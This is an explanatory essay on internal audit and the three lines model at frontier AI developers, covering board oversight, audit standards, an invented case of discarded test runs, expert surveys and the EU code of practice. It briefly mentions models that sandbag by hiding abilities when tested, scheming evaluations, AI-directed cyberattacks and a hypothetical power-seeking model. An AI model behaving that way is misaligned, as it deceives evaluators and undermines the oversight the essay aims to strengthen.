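# Internal audit and the three lines model at AI developers

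## What internal audit is and how the three lines divide the work

An internal audit function is a team that evaluates its own company's risk management, controls and governance. It reports to the board of directors instead of to the executives whose work it examines. The three lines model divides risk work between that team and the rest of the company. Both come from ordinary corporate governance and are especially common in finance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should set up such a team.

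One argument for an internal audit team is that non-executive directors depend on a company's executives for the information they use to judge those executives. The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk, and can replace senior executives, but its non-executive members work part-time and hold no management post. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (the agents) manage the risks and know more about them. Executives may also tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

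A board can be misinformed even if nobody lies to it. A test result may pass through the person who ran the test, a team lead, an executive and a slide before a director sees it, and at each step someone decides what to leave out. The result is management-framed reporting, meaning information that executives have chosen, summarised and interpreted before it reaches the board. In a December 2020 paper, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, asked how a board can know what is happening without independent assurance. The IIA has an interest in the answer, since its members are paid to provide that assurance. Directors can also talk to staff or hire consultants, but few of these other sources have standing access to the company's records.

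Outside corporate governance, "internal audit" means any audit carried out by people inside the organisation, such as engineers checking their own company's chatbot for bias before release. In corporate governance, as Schuett defines it, internal audit is a function that assesses the company's risk management practices to give the board assurance. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board, typically through the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and auditors. A team that tests models, however well, and reports to the head of research is therefore not an internal audit function in this sense.

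"Assurance" also has a technical meaning. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's rulebook, define it as a statement meant to raise confidence in a company's governance, risk management or controls, made after comparing them with established criteria. The statement is valuable because it rests on evidence and comes from someone who did not do the work being assessed. Internal auditors may also give advice, as long as they take on no management responsibilities. They need not be employees, because a company can contract the whole function out to a firm under the same rules.

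### The three lines

Nobody seems to know exactly where the model came from. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) found a similar approach in a 1999 document of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and probably the first explicit mention in 2003, in either a report by the UK's financial regulator or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. The IIA published its own version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised it in July 2020. The IIA's current version divides the work as follows.

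The first line provides the product and manages the risks that come with it. At an AI developer, the first line is the research and product teams. They identify what could go wrong with a model, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, and put safeguards in place.

The second line supplies expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. It usually includes risk management, compliance and information security. A second-line specialist might tell a product team that its test plan misses a known route to misuse, and might report the gap upwards if the team does nothing. The head of a second-line department can report directly to the board, and the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions. The IIA still considers these roles "never fully independent from management", because second-line advice feeds into management's decisions.

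Internal audit is the third line. It answers to the board, has access to the people and data it needs, and plans its work without interference. It also takes no part in running the business. For example, if its head has recently run a compliance programme, internal audit must not give assurance on that programme, and the board has to get that assurance from a qualified third party. External assurance providers, such as audit firms, add to the assurance the three lines provide.

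The 2020 revision changed the model's content as well as its name. In its announcement, *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), the institute explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. The model now includes the board. Compliance and Ethics' *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement* also welcomed the correction of the 2013 version, which had put all compliance work in the second line and so overlooked the compliance officer's role in senior management. The revised text treats the lines as roles that operate at the same time and that one team can combine, although internal audit must stay separate. Researchers who both build an AI model and advise colleagues on its risks, for example, may hold first-line and second-line roles at once. The IIA (2020) has since updated the paper once, in September 2024, to match the glossary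 of the new Standards.

Adoption of the three lines model looks high in two surveys that Schuett cites. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed the model. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said so (96% among financial institutions). The true figures may be lower, because both surveys asked auditors and the first left out people who had not heard of the model. High adoption also does not show that the model works. Critics dispute that it does, and Schuett found no high-quality study that had tested it.

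The second and third lines differ most clearly in what their heads tell the board. A chief risk officer, the most senior executive responsible for risk management, reports how much risk the company is carrying and what its controls have achieved. The chief audit executive, who heads the internal audit function, tells the board how far to trust that report. In Schuett's example, the chief audit executive tells the board that the company's method for evaluating risks is flawed. If a chief risk officer accurately reports a grave risk, the auditor can confirm the report, but the board still faces that risk. A low risk estimate from a bad method deserves an audit finding even if the true risk later proves to be low.

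Boards also hear from compliance officers, quality control and external auditors. If these groups work in isolation, they can exhaust the directors with overlapping reports and still leave some risks unexamined. Combined assurance is the practice of coordinating everyone who gives the board assurance. The IIA makes the chief audit executive responsible for this and suggests an assurance map, a grid with the company's main risks on one side and the providers of assurance on the other. An AI developer's map might list the theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) in one row and dangerous biological knowledge in another, with columns for the security department, the evaluation team, an outside evaluator and internal audit. An empty row means that nobody is covering that risk. The chief audit executive may rely on another provider's work, but must document why and stays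 responsible for the conclusion. According to Schuett, many companies find combined assurance hard to put into practice, often because they have not clearly separated the three lines.

### What makes the reporting line independent

The Standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Risk & Compliance's *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025), a reprint of the institute's own statement. They give the chief audit executive two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board, which approves the audit plan, receives the findings, and authorises appointment and removal, but only gives senior management input on the chief audit executive's pay. The administrative line covers day-to-day matters such as expenses and usually runs to an executive, preferably the chief executive.

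The IIA keeps the second of these because a position near the top gives auditors access to senior management and the standing to challenge it. Auditors placed lower may have to audit their own boss's work. The IIA gives the example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which that officer also runs. A developer would have the same problem if its chief audit executive reported to the head of research and audited the research teams' model tests.

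The founding document is the charter, which sets out the function's mandate, scope, position and reporting relationships. Most of the remaining powers divide like this:

| Matter | Who decides under the Standards |
|---|---|
| Charter | The chief audit executive drafts it; the board approves it |
| Audit plan, budget and resources | The board approves them |
| Appointment and removal of the chief audit executive | The board authorises both, with input from senior management |
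| Performance review and pay of the chief audit executive | Senior management, with input from the board |
| Expenses and personnel administration | The administrative line, as the charter describes |

The fourth row is a weakness, because a chief audit executive whose pay depends on the people under audit is less independent than the first three rows suggest. A company that wants more independence has to take the step itself of giving the board control over that pay.

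The board should also meet the chief audit executive without management present at least once a year, and the IIA regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. The chief audit executive should tell management that the meeting is taking place unless the subject is, for instance, misconduct by a senior executive. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the audit function is still independent and report any incident that may have impaired its independence, such as pressure to change a finding, restricted access to records, or a budget cut that makes the audit plan unworkable. If a disagreement with senior management could stop the auditors from doing their job, the board must get the facts and can then decide whether to step in.

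The word "must" in the Standards applies to the auditors. The Standards list what the board and senior management should do as "essential conditions", which the IIA cannot force a company to meet. If a board declines to control the audit budget, the chief audit executive has to explain the consequences, and may then agree to a substitute or record that the function cannot conform. An independent assessor reviews the function at least every five years and can see that record.

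### One audit, from plan to follow-up

The chief audit executive first assesses risks across the company and draws up a plan of audits, which the board approves. A good plan also lists the audits that would come next with more money, so directors can see what they are not funding.

For each audit, the IIA requires the auditors to tell the managers concerned about its objectives, scope and timing. The auditors study how the activity should work, identify its most significant risks, and choose criteria that describe how things ought to be. They use management's existing criteria, such as a written policy, if those are adequate. Otherwise, they identify better ones in discussion with senior management or the board. A work programme then lists the tasks, methods and people, and the chief audit executive approves it. If managers refuse access to staff or data and the two sides cannot resolve the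 dispute, it goes to the board.

During fieldwork, auditors find out how things actually are, which they call the condition. They interview people, watch processes and extract data. Evidence counts as more reliable if the auditor obtained it directly or a second source corroborates it, so a log file the auditor pulled from the system is better than a manager's summary of it. A gap between the criteria and the condition is a potential finding. The auditors look for its root cause together with management, and judge its significance by how likely the risk is and how much damage it could do. They must report any significant risk as a finding. Their working papers should be complete enough for another competent auditor to repeat the work and reach the same result.

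Managers see the findings before the report is final and can dispute them. The auditors must try to reach an understanding with them but need not change a result without a valid reason, and the report can include both positions. The report also ranks the findings, gives the auditors' conclusion on whether the controls work, and lists who must fix each problem and by when.

Management is responsible for fixing the problems that auditors find. The auditors track the fixes, ask about progress, and retest where the risk warrants it. If management misses a deadline, the auditors must obtain an explanation, and the chief audit executive must judge whether the delay means management has in effect accepted more risk than the company tolerates. If so, the chief audit executive takes the matter to senior management and, if that fails, to the board. The auditors have no power beyond that, because only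 the board can decide what to do about it.

### An invented example: ten discarded test runs

In this invented example, a developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. If a new model succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a certain hacking test, the company must add safeguards before release. The test team runs 50 attempts and the model succeeds in 12, or 24%. The team then reviews the runs and discards ten as faulty, including five successes. That leaves 7 successes in 40 attempts, or 17.5%, so the release can go ahead.

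The numbers alone are only weak evidence that something is off. If someone had removed ten of the 50 runs at random, the expected number of successes among them would have been 2.4, and the chance of removing five or more would have been a little under 5%. Removing three successes would have left 9 in 40, or 22.5%, still above the threshold. But faults may not be random. If the files for some runs contained the solution by mistake and the model copied it, those runs would be faulty, most of them would be successes, and discarding them would be correct. To tell whether the team discarded runs because they were faulty or because doing so gave a convenient result, someone has to find out when and why it discarded each one.

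Without a third line, the figure might reach the board as follows. The test lead writes "17.5%" in a memo, with a footnote that the team excluded ten runs for technical faults. The risk department, in the second line, checks the arithmetic, asks about the footnote and gets a plausible answer. The release date is close, and both departments answer to the same chief executive. The chief risk officer's report to the board then has one row for this test, which gives the 17.5% result, the 20% threshold and the conclusion that no further safeguards are needed, but omits the footnote. No one has written anything false, and a director who reads the row has no reason to ask about exclusions. A more stubborn risk department might well have caught the problem, but executives would still have decided whether to tell the board.

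Suppose the audit committee has approved an audit of how the company runs and reports capability tests. The auditors' criterion is the company's own test protocol, which allows staff to exclude a run only for a fault on a fixed list, and only if they record the fault before anyone scores the run. The auditors pull the run logs, scores and edit history themselves. They also check the 40 runs that the team kept, because applying the rule only to successes would do as much harm as having no rule.

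The edit history shows that scoring finished on a Tuesday, that the 24% figure circulated by email that evening, and that eight of the ten exclusions were made on Thursday. Those eight runs, three successes and five failures, are marked only "anomalous", which is not on the list of faults. Several failed runs that the team kept show the same anomaly. The other two excluded runs were both successes, and an automatic check had flagged a leaked solution in each before scoring. Only these two exclusions comply with the protocol.

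| Which runs count | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 12 | 50 | 24% |
| Without all ten discarded runs (reported figure) | 7 | 40 | 17.5% |
| Without the two runs that the protocol excludes | 10 | 48 | 20.8% |

The auditors find that the reported figure breaks the company's own rules and that a count under those rules puts the model just over the threshold. They do not claim to know the model's true success rate. With 48 attempts, the 95% confidence interval around 20.8% runs from roughly 12% to 34%, so they should recommend a new test with clean files and many more attempts. They identify the root cause as the software, which lets the same people score runs and exclude them afterwards. Management may reply that "anomalous" was a fair description, and the report can include that reply.

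The board now has a document from the chief risk officer that gives 17.5% and one from the chief audit executive that explains why the directors should not rely on that number. In a private session, the directors can ask who knew about the 24%. They may delay the release, order the new test, or accept the risk knowingly. If the logs had shown that the automatic check flagged all ten runs before scoring, the auditors would have told the board that 17.5% was sound. If the company had kept no record of when or why runs disappeared, the auditors could have reported the missing record itself as a finding.

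The outcome depends heavily on timing. An audit plan covers a selection of activities, often over a year. An auditor who reaches this test two months after release can only tell the board about a decision the board has already allowed. The Standards let a plan reserve hours for urgent requests. At a company that releases models every few months, the audit committee would probably have to use those hours or require an audit of test results before each release decision.

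## The case for an internal audit function at AI developers

Some risks that AI developers face, such as a model that behaves well only while people are testing it, need new research because nobody yet knows how to manage them. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that other weaknesses are organisational, and that developers should address them by copying established practice from older industries. When he published his article on internal audit in 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to have no chief risk officer, board risk committee or internal audit function. He used only public information, so some of these may have existed under other names.

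He expects an internal audit function to find risk management practices that do not work, give the board more accurate information, and give whistleblowers someone to turn to.

### Which teams belong in which line

In his paper on the three lines, Schuett gives the first responsibility for risk to whoever runs the work. At a research company, the lowest level is the research lead of an individual project. Research leads are below managers of broader areas such as reinforcement learning, and the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer is at the top. He advises against splitting this ultimate responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it. At a large technology company, the lowest level is the manager of an AI product. If AI is only one component of the product, as with the WaveNet speech model in Google Assistant, it is the lead of that component. His sample organisation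 chart includes the head of alignment, whose researchers try to make models behave as intended, among the first-line managers.

The second line consists of a risk management team under a chief risk officer and a legal and compliance team under its own executive. Lawyers who only advise belong there, but they move to the first line if they are responsible for the company's compliance. Technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams are harder to place. They could do second-line work, but he thinks they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies should arguably not give them the job. The employees who think most about catastrophic risk may then have no formal duty to challenge a product team. In 2023, medium-sized research companies usually had no risk management team. He named OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, as an exception.

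Internal audit is the third line in the three lines model. The big technology companies already have internal audit teams, but Jonas Schuett argues in "Three lines of defense against risks from AI" that these teams often neglect the risks AI poses to society, so the companies should add a sub-team or assign the task to a few existing auditors. The research companies would have to build a team from scratch. An ethics board could share the third-line work if it were independent of management but still part of the company. The auditors would also check how well the company has put the three lines into practice.

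One reason to assign roles this carefully is that two teams can each assume the other is handling a risk. Schuett acknowledges that his evidence of this happening at AI companies is thin. He finds it plausible that gaps between teams contributed to some of the many incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. No public data shows how many incidents involved such gaps.

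### Finding practices that do not work

Schuett regards this as one of the best arguments for the three lines model. He develops it mainly for model evaluations, the tests a developer runs to find out what an AI model can do. His 2024 article gives four reasons why evaluation results might be wrong or unreliable.

A developer may never have tested for a particular capability. Auditors could examine how the developer decides which tests to run and ask industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum what other developers test for.

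Laboratory test results may also reveal little about how a model behaves in the real world. Auditors could try to predict later results from an initial set. If the predictions fail, the people who decide on a release know to trust the tests less.

The people who test a model during training are often the people who build it. They have strong incentives to ship it quickly and may play down a worrying result without noticing. Auditors could sit in on the discussions of results and challenge the interpretation. The problem is smaller just before a release, when some developers have a separate team run tests with prompts that the builders have not seen.

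Most evaluations measure behaviour without explaining it. A model that recognised a test might hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors with enough technical skill could test how able and how inclined a model is to deceive evaluators in this way.

Two of these proposals are ordinary audit work. An auditor does not need a deep understanding of neural networks to ask who chose the tests or who stood to gain from a good result. Predicting evaluation results and testing for deception are open research problems, and research teams also want to hire the people who can work on them. An auditor who sits in on discussions and regularly argues about results is doing the second line's job, and may later have to audit decisions that she helped to shape.

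The argument also applies to security. A RAND report that Schuett cites suggested that frontier developers could not defend themselves against the most advanced attackers. Internal audit could check whether the company follows recognised standards for secure software and hire an outside red team, a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission.

Internal audit may be most useful for checking safety frameworks. As of 2024, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause development or deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. They might follow the framework's wording but ignore its purpose. The board might also think the framework is working when the company has never put parts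 of it into practice. Auditors can investigate this with their ordinary fieldwork.

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), an earlier version of the article, proposes some more direct methods. If a team uses a model to calculate a risk, the auditors redo the calculation. They might also ask an engineer to break a safety policy to see whether anyone catches it, or work out how they themselves would get around a safeguard.

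Schuett accepts that some staff at AI companies may already do parts of this kind of checking, but to his knowledge it is nobody's main responsibility, and the people who do it are not independent of management. He also would not want to rely on companies being careful when the stakes are high, for example by running long risk assessments before releasing their most advanced models. A long assessment can still contain a human error, and somebody can still find a way around it.

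### A better-informed board

Directors at most companies have the problem of depending on executives for information. Schuett thinks this matters more at AI developers because their boards take part in specific safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 required the board's involvement in certain decisions and allowed it to overrule senior management. Anthropic's framework of the same year required board approval for any changes to it. In 2024, most outside checks at these companies covered models, through evaluations and red teaming, and hardly anyone gave the boards assurance about internal governance.

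Schuett's cautionary example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, he returned and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. According to press reports, board members felt that Altman had withheld important information from them and had even lied. Schuett tells readers to treat these reports with caution because many details were not public, and he says it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed. In his view, the episode shows that a gap between what executives and directors know can have major consequences.

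If the directors doubted what executives told them about a safety process, internal auditors could have pulled the records and reported whether the process worked as described. The directors could have asked for this months before relations broke down. They would then have had documents to support their distrust, or a reason to drop it. A written finding might also have made the dismissal easier to explain to the staff.

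Auditors would have been much less useful if the problem was what a chief executive chose to leave out of a conversation. An audit plan covers processes and controls, and a private conversation may leave no record. A chief audit executive could have raised the omission in a private session with the directors, but only if they happened to know about it. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not make the decision last. Internal audit could not have solved that problem, because better information would not have guaranteed the directors the support of employees.

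### A contact for whistleblowers

The third benefit concerns whistleblowing about problems that auditors don't anticipate when they plan their work. In Schuett's example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. People outside the company cannot see this, and insiders may stay silent out of loyalty or fear of retaliation. Schuett expects whistleblower protection to become more important as growing commercial pressure increases the temptation to cut corners.

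Internal audit would give the engineer a contact who does not report to the research lead or to any manager above the lead. The contact would still be inside the company, which helps if the information itself is dangerous, such as a description of how to misuse the model. The auditors could take the case to the board, which could raise it with management before the release. The auditors could also advise the engineer on how to protect herself. Schuett admits that this is not a typical role for internal audit, although earlier writers have discussed it.

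The proposal leaves some practical problems open. Auditors cannot stop a manager from firing someone; only the board, more senior management or the law can. At a small company, requesting a particular set of logs the morning after a complaint may reveal who complained. An auditor who has personally advised the engineer will also find it harder to write an impartial report on how the company treated her. And if the board sides with the research lead, the engineer has no internal options left and has to decide whether to go outside the company. The contact point could still be useful, but it would need confidentiality rules and a promise from the board to act against retaliation.

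### What the proponents concede

Internal audit slows things down. Executives and researchers may find the auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and may resist them if they fear an audit will expose flaws in their work. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Even so, Schuett finds it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in some of its methods. A serious flaw could have led to a board investigation and a repeat of the assessment, delaying the release by further weeks or months.

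He argues that such a delay could be in the company's own interest, since rushed releases can be costly. Alphabet's share price fell by 9%, or $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is not very persuasive, because someone who audits risk management would have had little reason to check the facts in a product demonstration. His first argument, that society benefits if a company repeats a flawed assessment before it releases a dangerous model, is better. But that benefit goes mostly to other people, while the company bears the cost of the delay. This may be why he does not want to rely on voluntary adoption and expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

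Schuett also concedes that management can capture the auditors, and that few people know both AI and internal audit. Even a good internal audit team would be one layer of defence among several. In the 2023 version, he worried a little that the team could create a false sense of security, but doubted that people at AI companies would rely on it too much.

The 2023 version also recommends starting with a chief audit executive and two full-time auditors, then growing to three to five auditors over two years. It mentions a much cheaper option, in which one or two employees assess the company's risk management part-time, but this conflicts with the paper's own advice that auditors should hold no other role. An engineer who spends two days a week auditing colleagues and three days working with them is not independent in the sense the IIA requires.

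His most important concession is that no study had examined internal audit at an AI developer. He had to rely on other industries, where researchers have linked internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. He pointed out that these findings do not match the benefits he was claiming, and might not carry over to AI companies even if they did. He wrote that the benefits "remain somewhat speculative". The 2024 article cites much of the same research but no longer lists thin evidence among the main limitations, though it calls for empirical studies once a developer has set up an internal audit function.

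One of those studies comes fairly close to addressing the question. According to Schuett, it surveyed 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. But managers may feel safer after an audit whether or not their unit is safer, and companies do not choose at random which units to audit.

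Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because researchers cannot easily run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and companies set up the three lines in so many ways that comparisons are difficult. For now, the case depends on whether the reasoning about incentives and information is convincing. That reasoning seems enough to justify trying internal audit at a developer, given the modest cost of a small team, but it would be a poor basis for relaxing any other safeguard.

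Schuett is more sceptical about the side benefits. He doubts that the three lines model would help a developer much in recruiting risk managers or borrowing money more cheaply. He gives more weight to reputation, because the first developer with an internal audit function would probably receive most of the credit for it. In a footnote to the 2024 article, he draws on research on external audit to warn that being seen to undergo an audit can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than what the audit achieves.

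### What surveyed experts thought

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) provide the main survey evidence in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 experts from universities, civil society and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence to respond to 50 statements about what those companies should do, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. One statement was that the companies should have an internal audit team independent of senior management. According to Schuett, 86% agreed, or about 44 of the 51.

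Respondents supported nearly everything on the survey's list, with an average of 85.2% agreeing with each statement, so their support for internal audit is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. Ranked by average strength of agreement, internal audit came 36th of 50, behind a board risk committee (26th), a chief risk officer (27th) and third-party audits of governance (31st). Third-party audits of models came third, with 98% in favour. With so few respondents, a gap of five or ten places in the middle of the list may mean little, but the gap between third and 36th is more likely to reflect a real difference in support.

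Respondents also did not have to choose between an audit team and, for example, ten more safety researchers, and the statements gave no details about cost or timing. The researchers selected respondents for their knowledge and experience rather than at random, and their lead author was himself making the case for internal audit. The result shows that a group of well-informed people found the idea reasonable in 2023 but did not count it among their priorities. One respondent did suggest that developers use the three lines framework, which was not on the survey's list.

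### What to audit

The 2024 article left open exactly how a developer should set up its internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They wrote for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, partly to help companies carry out a commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their paper compares options using professional standards and examples from other companies, but does not test any of them.

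They sort possible audits into three levels:

| Level | A question for the auditors | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do? | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Would monitoring detect misuse, and could staff contain it? | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Do the right people make release decisions, with the right information? | Slowest | Low | Low |

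Model-level audits examine the source of the danger directly, but a new way around the model's safeguards can make their findings obsolete, and they do not cover theft of the model's weights. System-level audits can use mature methods from IT and security auditing. They can show whether the company would notice an attempt to bypass the safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. Governance-level audits rely mostly on interviews and documents, which makes them cheap but easy to pass with paperwork alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

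Gomez and colleagues rate combining audits at all three levels as the most resilient choice, because an audit at one level can reveal a weakness that audits at the others miss. It is also the most expensive choice. To limit disruption, they suggest spreading the audits out and using an assessment of the company's risks to decide which come first.

Their appendix gives an example in which auditors start with one risk, such as outsiders using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. They trace the steps that would lead to the harm and identify the control at each step that is supposed to stop it. These controls, each of which could be audited, include the test for hacking ability, the classifier that blocks harmful outputs, monitoring after release, incident response and the release decision. The illustrative plan allots 100 days to auditing the hacking test in the first quarter, 100 days to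 the classifier in the second, and 80 days to incident response in the third.

A quarter has only about 65 working days, so these are presumably days of auditor time. On that assumption, two full-time auditors, each working about 220 days a year, could complete four or five such audits a year if they did nothing else. Schuett had suggested two or more people for two to four weeks, or 20 to 40 days of auditor time per audit for a team of two. The two estimates differ by a factor of between two and five, and neither is based on experience at a frontier developer. If the higher one is closer to the truth, the small starting team in the 2023 paper could check only a fraction of the important controls each year.

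### Who does the work

A developer can employ its own auditors, hand the whole function to an outside firm, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular audits. The last option is called co-sourcing.

Auditors employed by the company know how it works, can follow up on old findings, and can examine sensitive material without it leaving the company's systems. Outsiders may doubt their impartiality because they are assessing their own employer. Recruiting auditors from the safety or research teams brings in technical skill, but these recruits may then have to check controls they recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues would require a cooling-off period before they do.

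An outside firm can start quickly and brings established methods, but it knows less about the company's technology and culture than in-house auditors would. It has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting or software. Its main disadvantage is security, because the company has to either share sensitive information widely or restrict the audits so tightly that they lose much of their value.

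They conclude that a developer gains the most flexibility from an internal chief audit executive who can call in outside specialists. The executive sets priorities and can keep the most sensitive material within the company, while the specialists supply skills the team lacks. This arrangement takes more coordination, and there is a risk that nobody is sure who is responsible for a finding. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced function to co-sourcing and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

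Gomez and colleagues' model for keeping sensitive material away from specialists is a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had written a report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, and METR reviewed it largely through Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, without directly inspecting much of the underlying evidence. This protects secrets, but the specialists depend on what the company's staff tell them, which is the problem that internal audit is supposed to solve for the board. Co-sourcing would improve on this arrangement if the company's own auditors checked the answers against the records before the specialists used them. Without that step, the "high" rating that Gomez and colleagues give co-sourcing for independence seems generous.

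### How often to audit

A company has to decide both how often to revise its audit plan and how often to audit each area. Revising the plan takes few resources beyond the chief audit executive's time. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues consider that too infrequent for a frontier developer and recommend, as a minimum, an annual plan with regular updates, for instance every quarter.

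They illustrate the point with two disclosures by Anthropic. In August 2025, the company reported cyberattacks that used its model and that humans closely directed. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI performed 80–90% of the work. Resources allocated under an audit plan from that summer might have been in the wrong areas by winter.

Audits themselves take more work, both for the auditors and the people they interview. Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year, and the paper keeps that as the baseline. Annual audits work best for governance and stable systems. Audits every three or six months keep findings more current but take engineers and safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve them for the highest-risk areas, or for the period after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capability.

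The paper recommends rapid reviews for problems that cannot wait for the next scheduled audit. These reviews cover one narrow question and give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. A newly discovered way of bypassing a model's safeguards could trigger one, as could a release that went ahead without the required safety approval.

A rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so the audit would take up between two-fifths and half of that time. If it starts when the final test results are available, it may therefore finish too late to inform the release decision.

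Continuous auditing could fill part of that gap. Software collects evidence automatically and flags problems in near real time, for example when somebody gains access to an unreleased model without authorisation. After the initial set-up, it also places fewer demands on staff. However, the software is expensive to build and maintain, handles large amounts of sensitive data, and needs auditing itself. Gomez and colleagues recommend continuous auditing as a complement to periodic audits, mainly for technical systems, and regard it as the least mature of the options. The software could record that a team excluded ten test runs after scoring them, but a person would still have to find out why.

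### What auditors may see

The access that internal auditors normally expect is riskier at an AI developer, because every extra person who can reach the model weights is an extra route by which someone could steal them. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types and recommend a different kind of access for each:

| Information | Examples | What auditors lose without it | Recommended access |
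|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | A sound audit plan and any serious governance audit | Ordinary company systems |
| Procedural | Operating procedures, system documentation, test methods | The ability to judge whether a control is well designed | Ordinary systems, with a confidentiality agreement and limits on handling documents |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | The ability to tell whether staff follow the procedures | Controlled access and supervised review of messages |
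| Technical | Model weights, logs, evaluation results, code | Direct evidence of how models and systems behave | Secure rooms, time limits and monitoring |

An audit's outcome can depend on whether the auditor sees operational information or only procedural information. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of daily practice found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. An auditor who had read only the procedures might have found nothing wrong.

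The paper recommends tiered access to technical information. General auditors see policies, governance documents, and personnel and financial records. A smaller group of technical evaluators may examine model weights, security incidents and the results of dangerous capability tests, but only in a clean room. This is a closed environment with no outside network access, which logs everything the evaluators do and prevents them from copying text, attaching a drive or capturing the screen. To examine the most sensitive material, they would have to go to a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

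A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they may make. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend), OpenAI let Apollo read the models' internal reasoning for a limited period and at a limited rate. OpenAI does not normally show this reasoning to outsiders.

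With this kind of access, auditors could run simple, revealing checks. The appendix suggests comparing cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that the company released the same model it tested for safety. Auditors could also look for any documented case in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. If there are none, the directors would probably want to know, though the framework may still be sound.

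If a company refuses technical access even under these conditions, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

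## What rules, agreements and companies now provide for

The text closest to Schuett's proposal is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of these models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter sets out ten commitments for the developers of such models, and Commitment 8 is about who inside the company is responsible for what.

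### Commitment 8 of the EU code

A signatory has to define four responsibilities for systemic risk and allocate them across the company. The code also describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the sufficient arrangement | Nearest match in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | The board |
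| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | Second line |
| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent | Third line |

The drafters presumably had the three lines model in mind. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs listed on the cover, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also employs Schuett.

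Commitment 8 names a chief audit executive and an internal audit function only as examples. A company could instead assign assurance to "a relevant sub-committee", and the code includes internal assurance providers in its list of company levels only "if available". A developer without internal auditors can still argue that it has an equivalent. At smaller companies, the board can assess the risk processes itself from time to time, for example when it approves the company's review of its own safety framework. In that case, the directors are again judging management's work from documents that management produced.

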